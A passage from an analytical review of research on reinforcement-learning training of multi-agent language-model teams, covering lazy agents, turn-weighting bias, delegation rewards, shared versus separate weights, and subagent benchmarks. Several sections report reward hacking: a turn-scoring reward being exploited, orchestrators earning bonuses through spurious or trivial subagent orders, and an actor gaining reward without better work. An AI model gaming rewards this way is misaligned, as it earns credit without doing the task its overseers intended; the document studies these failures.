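| Dr. MAMR | 48.07 | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA's average rose with training at every model size, even at 7B, where the division of labor was disappearing. But it stayed below the average of a single model trained alone, so the second agent was not worth adding.

Two of these benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23, are very small. Their score increments imply that they have 30 and 40 problems, yet each counts for a seventh of the average. At 7B, Dr. MAMR solved one more AIME24 problem and three more AMC23 problems than the single model, and those four problems account for almost half of its 3.35-point lead. The order stays the same without the two benchmarks, with averages of 65.3 for Dr. MAMR, 62.8 for the single model and 60.1 for ReMA.

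### Does training favor short exchanges?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's training objective, which averages over the turns in each exchange:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ (term for turn t of exchange i)

G is the number of exchanges in the group and Tᵢ is the number of turns in exchange i. Dividing by Tᵢ keeps long exchanges from dominating training, but it also gives each turn of a short exchange more weight.

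| Exchange | Weight of each turn | Right answer, advantage +1 | Wrong answer, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns | 1/2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Five turns | 1/5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

If both exchanges end correctly, training reinforces a turn in the short one 2.5 times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point, the shorter exchange gets the larger update unless the longer one's gradient, before the division, is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. They also found that in the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. Training would therefore reinforce these lazy exchanges more strongly whenever they succeed.

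They say the bias also holds for wrong answers because training penalizes the shorter exchange less, but their formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, the shorter exchange's weight of 1/2 gives −0.5, a larger penalty than the −0.2 that a weight of 1/5 gives the longer one. The theorem compares only the sizes of the updates, and a larger update after a wrong answer is a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the corresponding effect of dividing by the number of tokens, which favors short right answers and long wrong ones.

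The correction matters because GRPO's advantages balance out within each group. Suppose the model answers one question in four two-turn and four five-turn exchanges, and half of the eight answers are right. The right answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Adding up the weighted advantages for one turn of each exchange gives the net push on each type:

| Right answers | Push on two-turn exchanges | Push on five-turn exchanges |
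|---|---|---|
| 3 short, 1 long | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 short, 2 long | 0 | 0 |
| 1 short, 3 long | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Dividing by the number of turns amplifies whatever the agents learn from short exchanges, good or bad, so it favors neither short nor long exchanges if both succeed equally often. It can therefore explain laziness only if lazy exchanges also succeed more often than others, which the turn counts do not show. They plausibly do when the planner can solve the question alone, since a second agent can then only add delay or mistakes.

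ReMA's objective also averages each reply's loss over that reply's tokens, so each token in a blank reply of one or two tokens gets far more weight than each token in a careful calculation of hundreds. This may make blank replies unusually easy to reinforce when the planner's answer is right.

### Rewarding influence and restarts

Dr. MAMR stops dividing by the number of turns and adds two rewards. One is for a message's influence on the next one. This reward would depend heavily on wording if it were measured for each message separately, so Dr. MAMR averages the influence of messages from different exchanges that express nearly the same idea. It finds them by using a small language model to turn each message into a vector, then grouping vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

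This reward measures a message's influence by comparing the probability of the next message with and without it. The printed formula subtracts the log probability with the message from the log probability without it, which would give the lowest scores to the messages that do most to make the next message more likely. This is probably a notation error, because the reasoner's influence rose steadily during training. That rise is weak evidence that the reasoner did useful work, because the objective rewards influence directly.

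The other reward addresses a side effect of longer exchanges, which is that a model can keep relying on an early mistake. Dr. MAMR's reasoner can send a restart signal, discard its earlier replies and begin again from the planner's instructions. The program rewards a restart if hiding the earlier replies makes a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and penalizes it in the opposite cases. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart. Part of Dr. MAMR's lead could come from these extra examples.

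They also removed each change in turn at 7B. The table adds ReMA and the single model for comparison.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| Without restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |
| Dividing by turns again | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
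| One model trained alone | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 |

Without the influence reward, the team scored below the single model on all four benchmarks, even though training no longer divided by the number of turns. That division is therefore at most part of the cause. Restoring the division also erased the team's lead, so the repair needed both changes. These tests compare only scores, so they don't show how much each change helped keep the reasoner active.

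Zhang and colleagues scored each turn with a separate model that judges reasoning steps, and training failed after about 30 training steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. But their equation adds the score to the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, not to the reply's advantage. Adding a number there doesn't by itself make any text more or less likely. It mainly changes which updates GRPO blocks to limit step size. If the program followed the equation, the failure is little evidence against rewarding individual turns.

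### Trained teams against one trained model

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, tested three kinds of team:

- **Generator and evaluator:** The generator answers, and the evaluator accepts the answer or returns it with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem.
- **Voting:** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
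- **Orchestrator and workers:** The orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer gives the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues trained each team on mathematics and on programming, with Qwen3 models of three sizes. In half the runs, all the roles shared one adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In the other half, each type of role had its own. Every role received the reward for the final answer. They ran each of the 36 configurations with one random seed, and they treat differences below about 2 points as ties.

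For comparison, they trained one model to answer alone, then put it in every role of the untrained team. The table gives the best accuracy on mathematics, in percent.

| Team | Size | Untrained | Shared adapter | Separate adapters | Single-trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| | 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| | 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
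| Voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| | 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| | 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| | 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| | 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

Training improved every team. But a model that had never trained as part of a team did at least as well as the trained voting and orchestrator-worker teams. Only the generator and evaluator with separate adapters clearly beat it at every size, except on programming, where that pair won at the two smaller sizes but lost by 9 points at 4B.

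The main reason is that the solving roles learned less than the model trained alone. The next table breaks down the 4B results with separate adapters. It comes from a separate evaluation, so the final scores differ slightly.

| Team | Solving role's own answers | Model trained alone | Team's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 56% | 60% | 68% |
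| Generator and evaluator | 40%, first attempt | 64% | 75% |

A trained team can beat a model trained alone only if the team's structure adds more than its solving roles lose, and the same structure can also help that model. A 4B model trained alone scored 74.0 percent with a simple vote over three of its answers and no aggregator.

The shared reward explains only part of the solving roles' loss. On mathematics, about 25 percent of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong, as were 36 percent of the workers'. But when Zeng and colleagues scored each voter on its own answer in one 1.7B run, the voters still fell behind the model trained alone as training went on.

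Some agents also stayed active but ended up with jobs so simple that a few lines of ordinary code could do much of their work. With separate adapters, the trained aggregator was only about half a point more accurate than a vote count at the two smaller sizes, and 3.1 points more accurate at 4B. The 4B synthesizer wrote only an answer 41 percent of the time. In the 523 of those cases where the workers had a clear favorite, it repeated that answer 519 times.

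### Why the generator and evaluator did better

The generator and evaluator learned to use their extra turns to get around a limit of 5,120 tokens per attempt at a mathematics problem. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, and the evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back. With the 4B model, 838 of 1,412 first attempts were wrong because they hit the limit, and later attempts corrected 503 of them. Only 11 first attempts were finished but wrong, and the pair corrected none of those.

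Zeng and colleagues then replaced parts of the pair to see what each contributed:

| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator and evaluator | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Trained generator, retry only if cut off | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Trained generator, first attempt only | 9.6 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Model trained alone, retry only if cut off | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Model trained alone, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |

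At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule to retry unfinished answers did about as well as the trained evaluator. With a longer length limit, the model trained alone also reached most or all of the pair's accuracy. At 4B, it used about 3,600 tokens per problem, compared with the pair's 7,600. The two roles had learned to work together, but mainly to get around a length limit that the designer could have raised.

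At 0.6B the evaluator mattered more because it often solved the problem itself, when it was meant to check the generator's work. The pair corrected 408 wrong first attempts, and in 344 of them the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did. This resembles ReMA's planner taking over the calculation, although here the generator was not idle and the team had the highest score of any at that size.

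The pair's training also weighted turns differently from ReMA's. Zeng and colleagues average over individual outputs, so an exchange with three attempts contributes three generator outputs, and turns in short exchanges get no extra weight. The pair learned to use more turns. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that dividing by the number of turns matters, but the length limit also gave the pair a strong reason to continue.

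### Short outputs and the shared gradient

A shared adapter usually trained more slowly and reached a lower peak accuracy. Zeng and colleagues traced much of this to the difference in output length between roles. The program averages the loss over the tokens in each output, then over outputs. In the 1.7B voting team, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so one aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as one voter token.

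Outputs with equal weight still produce gradients of different sizes. The gradients from individual tokens partly cancel when averaged, and they cancel more over a long output. In a rough model where they point in random directions, the size of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. If the aggregator's output has 163 tokens and each of three voters' outputs has 2,241, the ratio of the aggregator's gradient to the voters' combined gradient would be √2241 to √(3 × 163). The aggregator would then contribute about 68 percent of the total, though it produces only 25 percent of the outputs.

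On mathematics, the measured shares were even larger. The aggregator accounted for 76 to 90 percent of the shared gradient at 1.7B and 91 to 96 percent at 4B, so most of each update went into choosing among answers rather than producing better ones. On programming at 1.7B, where both roles wrote about 850 tokens, the aggregator's share was 15 to 33 percent.

To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues gave more weight to roles with longer outputs when training the shared adapter in the 1.7B voting team. The reweighted adapter took 136 training steps to make 90 percent of the improvement that both it and the ordinary shared adapter achieved, compared with 281 steps for the ordinary one. The reweighted adapter also reached about the same peak as separate adapters. The ordinary shared adapter's slow start had therefore come largely from how training weighted the roles, which an engineer can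 change without giving each role its own parameters.

Separate adapters had a different problem. The three voters' adapter received three optimizer updates per training step, while the aggregator's received one. After the 4B voting team's score peaked, the voters' behavior became increasingly random, and the score fell from 68.1 percent at step 100 to 54.9 percent at step 215. At 1.7B, combining the three updates into one prevented the decline for as long as Zeng and colleagues tested it. The reweighted shared adapter also declined, so separate weights alone were not the cause.

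The team's final score can hide much of such a decline. Between steps 100 and 180, the 4B workers' own accuracy fell from 56 to 34 percent, while the team's fell only from 68 to 61 percent. By the end, the synthesizer answered correctly on 16 percent of all problems even though every worker had failed on them.

### Training only the planner

Training one role and freezing the others avoids dividing the gradient between roles. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a system that carries out tasks on websites. A planner sets subgoals, an actor clicks and types, and a memory manager supplies notes from earlier tasks. A separate model scores each complete attempt, and only the planner learns from the score.

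They had reason to expect most of the benefit to come from the planner. When they replaced one part at a time with a larger model, a larger planner improved success almost as much as enlarging all three parts. A larger actor helped less, and a larger memory manager helped least.

| Site | Planner trained | Actor trained | Both trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
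| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

Training only the planner beat joint training on two sites, tied on one and lost on one. It averaged 48.5 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for joint training. Judging from the percentages, each site had a little over 40 tasks, so planner-only training lost by about two tasks on Coursera and won by about eight on Amazon.

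Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to role confusion, because one set of weights had to learn both long-range planning and precise clicks. But the experiment introduced joint training and shared weights together, so it can't show whether joint training would also have done worse with separate weights. They suggest training separate planners and actors in alternation, which would roughly double the cost, but they did not test this.

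Training the planner and worker in alternation would keep one fixed while the other learns. A change in the score could then be credited to the one being trained, as it can when the worker is frozen. But the worker would still change between the planner's training phases, so the planner might have to relearn what the worker can do. The results from Goyal and colleagues' ant maze are mixed, since MLSH, which also trained in phases, beat option-critic only in the easier version.

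Freezing one part also limits what the team can learn. The Kimi Team freezes its subagents to make credit assignment clearer, and Wu and colleagues' actor could already follow instructions well enough for a better planner to help. If a frozen actor can't operate a certain menu, no plan will give it that skill. HIRO's ant had the same problem when its frozen worker reached places that required new movements.

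### Shared or separate weights

Zeng and colleagues' results mostly favor separate weights, at least until the later decline. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report results that favor shared weights in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. Their system translates a planning problem from English into a formal language so that a conventional solver program can find a plan. One 7B model plays three roles, which share about 95 percent of their weights. The actor writes the translation, the judge predicts whether the solver will succeed with it, and the editor uses the solver's error messages to repair failed attempts.

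On a block-stacking task with scrambled names, the shared model succeeded 71 percent of the time, while three separate 7B models scored zero. Zhang, Mao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for sharing. A separate actor can change any of its weights to raise its reward without making better translations. If most weights are shared, the same change also affects the judge and the editor, and their training will counteract it. Under the paper's assumptions, the possible gain from this kind of change grows with the square root of the number of weights that only the actor uses. Only about 1.67 percent of the weights are specific to each role, so sharing would reduce the gain by a factor of about √60, or nearly 8.

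The theory does not easily explain a score of zero. It predicts that separate models will be better at earning undeserved reward, but most of the actor's possible reward comes from solver success, which these models never achieved. The judge's score adds at most 0.3, so an actor could in principle have learned to raise that score instead, but the experiment does not show that it did.

Other results make the score of zero look more like a failed training run than a general property of separate weights. The untrained base model scored 32 percent on the same task with a standard prompting method. The same comparison of roles also lists zero for an actor and editor without a judge, but another table lists 13 percent for a version without the judge, on a stricter measure. These results conflict unless the two versions differ in some other way. The comparison also covers only one task.

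Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found that small language-model agents trained to play cooperative games on a grid drifted toward identical behavior when they shared one adapter. Mao and Perrault attribute this to training, which averages the gradients of conflicting roles. When each agent had its own adapter, some agents in a game called Cleanup learned to clean the river while others gathered apples, although nobody had assigned them these roles. The agents had no manager, and each chose from a menu of ready-made options such as "clean the nearest dirt".

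A shared model can play different roles if its input specifies the role. The translation system gives each role a learned label and a small set of private weights, and all the roles work on the same formal text, so much of what is learned for one role can help the others. The agents in Cleanup shared one set of weights and had no role labels, so they had to learn to behave differently despite being similar. These differences may explain why sharing weights helped in the translation system and hurt in Cleanup, but neither study varied the labels and the weights separately.

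Separate weights did not guarantee a division of labor either. Mao and Perrault used the same training method in two layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. In Asymmetric Advantages, where one agent can complete an order alone, the team earned a high reward while one agent did all the work and the other stood idle. In Forced Coordination, every delivery required both agents to contribute. In another game, Commons Harvest, the reward hardly changed during training, but the agents learned to leave enough apples for the trees to recover.

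## When does an orchestrator stop delegating?

Like the Overcooked agent that could complete an order alone, an orchestrator can usually do its subagents' work itself, such as running searches or writing code. If training leads it to work alone even on large jobs that it could split up, the result is called serial collapse. *Kimi K2.5* lists this as a common failure in training orchestrators. Serial collapse is a local optimum, meaning that small changes in the orchestrator's behavior lower its reward even though a larger change would raise it.

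### Why delegation can disappear early in training

Delegating takes skills that working alone does not. The orchestrator has to find parts of the job that don't depend on each other, write instructions that a subagent can understand without having seen the rest, and combine the reports. Suppose a new orchestrator solves 50 percent of its tasks when it works alone and 40 percent when it delegates, and it delegates on one attempt in five. Its average reward is 0.48, so the average advantage is −0.08 for delegated attempts and +0.02 for solo attempts. Training therefore makes delegation rarer, even if the orchestrator would solve 70 percent of its tasks by delegating after enough practice.

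The orchestrator then gets less and less practice at delegating. If training compares 16 attempts at each task and the orchestrator delegates 20 percent of the time, about 97 percent of the groups contain at least one delegated attempt. At 1 percent, only about 15 percent do, and the other groups give no information about delegation. A similar loop leaves rarely used subpolicies untrained, but here the neglected part is one of the orchestrator's own skills.

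*Kimi K2.5* gives a more general reason: feedback from independent subagents is late, sparse and constantly changing. Moonshot's orchestrator can start up to 100 subagents, which may make 1,500 tool calls between them. It is hard to tell from a single score at the end whether any one decision to delegate was wise.

Zhang also points out that when the orchestrator works alone, no subagents run, so the record doesn't show what they would have found. Average scores can't fill this gap, because an orchestrator may delegate mainly on hard jobs. Suppose it solves 40 percent of hard jobs with subagents and 80 percent of easy jobs alone. Delegation then looks harmful, although the orchestrator might have solved only 20 percent of the hard jobs alone. Repeated attempts at the same job give a fairer comparison, but only if some of them delegate and others don't. Even then, two attempts may have little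 in common by the thirtieth step. Zhang offers no formal proof of this argument.

### Paying the orchestrator to delegate

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. Its frozen subagents ran on earlier saved versions of the model, and training treated their reports like any other tool output. To save compute, the team began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

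r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first part scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and the third rewards it for the share of subagents that finish their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The parallelism reward has the opposite effect to a deliberation cost. It is meant to make the orchestrator practice delegating while it is still bad at it. In the example above, a bonus of 0.15 for delegating would raise the average reward of a delegated attempt from 0.40 to 0.55, above the 0.50 for working alone.

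By itself, this bonus encourages what *Kimi K2.5* calls spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. In this example, the orchestrator earns 0.03 for each subagent, up to ten subagents, and up to 0.20 for finished subtasks.

| Plan | Success rate | With parallelism reward only | With both extra rewards | After both have faded |
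|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Four useful subtasks, 90% finished | 70% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Ten vague orders, 10% finished, then work alone | 60% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Ten trivial orders, all finished, then work alone | 60% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

With only the parallelism reward, ten useless subagents earn more than four useful ones. Adding the finishing reward makes the four useful subagents score higher than ten with vague orders, because subagents rarely complete an order that makes no sense. But an orchestrator can still collect both rewards by asking ten subagents to reply "OK". That plan becomes unattractive only as the extra rewards fade. They need to last long enough for the orchestrator to learn to delegate well, but if they last too long, it may learn a habit of giving trivial orders.

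### Counting the longest chain of steps

After the extra rewards have faded, nothing pays the orchestrator for delegating as such. If it could solve a task equally well alone, the indifference argument would apply again. Moonshot dealt with this by limiting how long a job may take, and by counting only the steps that the orchestrator has to wait for:

Critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub)

The sum runs over the stages of a job. S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the most steps any subagent takes in that stage. Suppose a job needs 100 searches, and an orchestrator that delegates them uses one step to start the subagents and one to write the answer.

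| Plan | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does every search | 100 | 100 |
| Ten subagents do 10 searches each | 12 | 102 |
| One subagent does 91 searches, nine do 1 each | 93 | 102 |
| Ten subagents reply "OK", then the orchestrator does every search | 102 | 111 |

Only the even split finishes the job within a limit of 50 critical steps. Limiting critical steps saves time but not necessarily money, because the measure doesn't count the total amount of work.

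Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts never told the orchestrator to delegate. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This shows that an orchestrator can keep delegating when its designers make working alone a poor way to earn the final reward. But Moonshot used the frozen subagents, the extra rewards, the step limit and the choice of tasks together, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

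The finished system scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, while the same model alone scored 60.6. Much of that gap comes from the single agent running out of context. When it could discard old tool results, it scored 74.9 percent, which closed 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the system raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 percent and reached a given score three to more than four times as fast. A single agent that overflowed its context on WideSearch automatically failed the task, so some of this gain may also come from the single agent's context limit.

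### One subagent with nearly all the work

Work can also pile up on a single subagent. The selection loop can cause this if the subagents learn, but Kimi K2.5's subagents are frozen. Its orchestrator could still learn to rely on one of them, and neither extra reward would prevent that. In the third row of the table above, the orchestrator starts ten subagents and all of them finish, so it receives both rewards in full even though one subagent did 91 percent of the searches. Only the count of critical steps scores this plan worse than an even split.

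There is little evidence about how often trained orchestrators stop delegating. The closest evidence comes from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 1,062 runs in which commercial coding agents could start subagents. These agents spread work too widely much more often than they concentrated it too much. Of the 804 coordination failures identified, 154 involved the main agent starting so many subagents that it ran out of time or other resources, and 9 involved it giving a subagent too large a task.

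### Training every agent on one reward

Moonshot froze its subagents partly because it expected joint training to be unstable. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) instead trained all the agents together. Their orchestrator, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists, who stay for the whole job, share files and message each other. The system adds up all the agents' rewards, calculates a single group-relative advantage from the total, as GRPO does, and applies it to every token that any agent wrote. It does not estimate what each agent contributed.

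All nine agents use one set of weights, so they can differ only in their inputs, such as their role descriptions, their messages and the record of their own work. The CEO assigns the specialists their roles, whereas Mao and Perrault's agents in Cleanup have to discover their own. Sharing the weights also breaks the feedback loop that favors a busy worker, because training one specialist changes the model they all use.

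A deadline gives an orchestrator a reason to learn to delegate. Zarov and colleagues mostly chose tasks that give partial credit, such as software projects scored by the share of tests passed, and stopped each attempt when time ran out. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. Suppose one agent gets 10 tests per hour to pass, while a team spends half an hour planning and then gets 30 per hour. After two hours, the single agent has 20 tests passing and the team has 45. If the project has only 15 tests, both finish in time and earn the same reward. Zarov and colleagues point out that their method gives no bonus for finishing early, so the deadline favors delegation only when the job is too large for one agent to finish in time.

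They also penalized the CEO for hiring too few agents. Each attempt has a hiring budget, which is zero for 20 percent of attempts and up to eight agents for the rest. The penalty is proportional to the number of unfilled places. If the penalty is 0.02 per unfilled place, a CEO that hires three of eight specialists and earns a reward of 0.50 ends up with 0.40. A CEO that hires all eight and earns 0.45 has no penalty, so training favors the larger team even though the smaller one did better work.

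Because of this penalty, the hiring in Avalon-M1 is not evidence that agents trained on a shared reward will choose to delegate. The CEO also begins every job in a planning mode that requires it to design an organization. The training shows that agents can learn to work together when delegation is largely compulsory. It does not show whether the CEO would still delegate if it were not penalized for leaving the budget unspent.

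### How the specialists divided the work

The penalty counts only how many specialists are hired, so they could satisfy it while doing nothing, like the lazy agents in ReMA. Zarov and colleagues found that teams with more specialists wrote more code, but output grew much more slowly than the number of specialists. On long tasks, the number of lines grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so a team with eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as a team with one. If every agent, including the CEO, had written the same amount, the ratio would have been 4.5. Adding specialists increased output more on open-ended tasks, where the exponent was 0.66, than on tasks with a fixed specification, where it was 0.31. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, because a specialist that tests or reviews code writes few of them.

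The roles changed over 200 training steps. In software projects, lead roles such as "Lead Engineer" made up about 1 percent of hires for the first 80 steps and 11 percent by the end. The share of opening plans that gave each specialist its own component to build fell from 71 percent early in training to 36 percent. Plans in which one agent owned the code and others tested or reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent.

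A lead in these teams mainly builds. It made about twice as many tool calls that produced something as the other specialists did, and spent 6.5 percent of its calls on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the rest. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. This is a mild version of one worker taking over the central job, but the other specialists stayed active. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent.

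The time limit also rose during training, which could have encouraged plans where testing follows building. The longer limit probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the share of plans split by component also fell, from 62 to 17 percent, on benchmarks outside the training set, where the time limit stayed fixed. Zarov and colleagues do not know how much the new roles contributed to performance.

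### Does Avalon's team beat one agent?

The model's average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 percent before reinforcement learning to 51.8 percent after it. This average combines results for four hiring budgets, including a budget of zero, so it measures the model's overall improvement rather than what the specialists add. With eight hires, the trained model scored 3.6 points higher on average than it did alone, and it did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

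Models that hadn't trained in this setup did worse with eight hires than alone. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points. Training therefore seems to have made the specialists useful, although Nemotron may have lost points only because the tools were unfamiliar. Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so we don't know whether training the whole team was a better use of computing power than training one agent.

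They compared the team with two other ways of using more computation. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents attempted the task separately and the same model chose one of their answers. The table gives percentage scores on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Alone | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | One agent, longer | Eight separate attempts |
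|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematics) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (fixing software) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

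Zarov and colleagues tested a single agent that worked longer on 14 benchmarks. On the 11 where the eight-hire team beat the ordinary single agent, working longer achieved about four fifths of the team's gain, so most of the benefit came from extra computation, which one agent can use too. More hires did not always help, and the eight-hire team did worse than one agent on the two coding benchmarks in the table.

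The team's clearer advantage is speed, since its agents generate tokens at the same time. The longer single agent took about three times as long as the team, and the eight separate attempts took nearly twice as long. Zarov and colleagues calculate these times from token counts and tool use, so that a busy server doesn't distort them. But delegation delays the start of the work. On EdgeBench, which gives agents up to 12 hours for open-ended research and engineering problems, the single agent led for about the first 24 minutes. Teams of two and four hires then overtook it, but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead.

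### Coding agents on short and long tasks

Commercial coding agents offer a test of delegation without a hiring penalty. Once the user allows subagents, the main agent decides whether to start them. According to Zhang, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose in their public documents whether they trained Codex and Claude Code to coordinate. Results from these products can therefore show when delegation helps, but not which training method led the agents to delegate.

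Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the average share of tests passed when subagents were available. It lists the benchmarks roughly from the smallest amount of code to the largest.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fix one problem) | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 |
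| RepoZero (translate a package) | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 |
| NL2Repo (write a library from a description) | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 |
| ProgramBench (rebuild a program) | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| LoopsBench (extend a large project) | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 |

Subagents helped all three products only on LoopsBench, where the work is largest. That evidence is weak because it comes from 28 tasks with one run per setting. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code passed less than 2 percent of the tests with or without subagents, so those two differences mean little. With subagents, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens overall.

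They usually didn't save time either. Average running time rose in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark. In one task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two subagents had reported back when time ran out, and the orchestrator never assembled or tested the results. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. Kimi K2.5's formula accounts for this kind of delay by taking the maximum over subagents, since a stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent.

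Li and colleagues also studied 131 pairs of runs in which the version with subagents did better. In some, subagents built separate parts that the main agent could easily combine. For example, eight subagents helped rebuild a text-extraction library in 468 seconds, compared with 734 for one agent. In others, a subagent tried a different solution or found a mistake in the main agent's work. The researchers selected these pairs for their good results, so the pairs can be used to study how delegation helps but not to estimate how often it does.

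### When a stronger single agent catches up

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked what subagents provide that a single agent lacks. They mainly used Codex with three successive OpenAI models, on tasks that require building a whole program or library. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well. Two identical runs on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than the gain from subagents.

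The average gain was larger on 16 hard program-rebuilding tasks, at least with the oldest model. There, the single agent often stopped too soon. In all 17 runs that Lyu and colleagues read, it stopped right after one of its own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. They then added a sentence telling the single agent to explore the original program's behavior first and check its own version against it.

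| Model | Single agent | Average gain from subagents | Average gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence gave the single agent about three quarters of the gain from subagents, while raising the cost by 50 percent instead of 275 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol worked about twice as long before stopping and needed both the sentence and subagents less. When the task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47 percent of the tests, and subagents raised this to 77 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone, and subagents added only 2 percentage points.

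The downward trend is less certain than it looks from the averages. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three models. Over all 16 tasks, it went from 4.9 to 6.7 to 3.1. A stronger model clearly removed the benefit on some tasks, but there are too few tasks, and the results vary too much, to establish a general decline.

Stopping too early can't explain every gain from subagents. In an experiment on three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues told the agents to continue each time they stopped, until a budget of several hours ran out. On delta, a program for displaying differences between files, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents finished 16.2 points ahead of the single agent. It also led when both versions had spent the same amount. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team used 22. Telling a single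 agent to divide its work into modules and test each one accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

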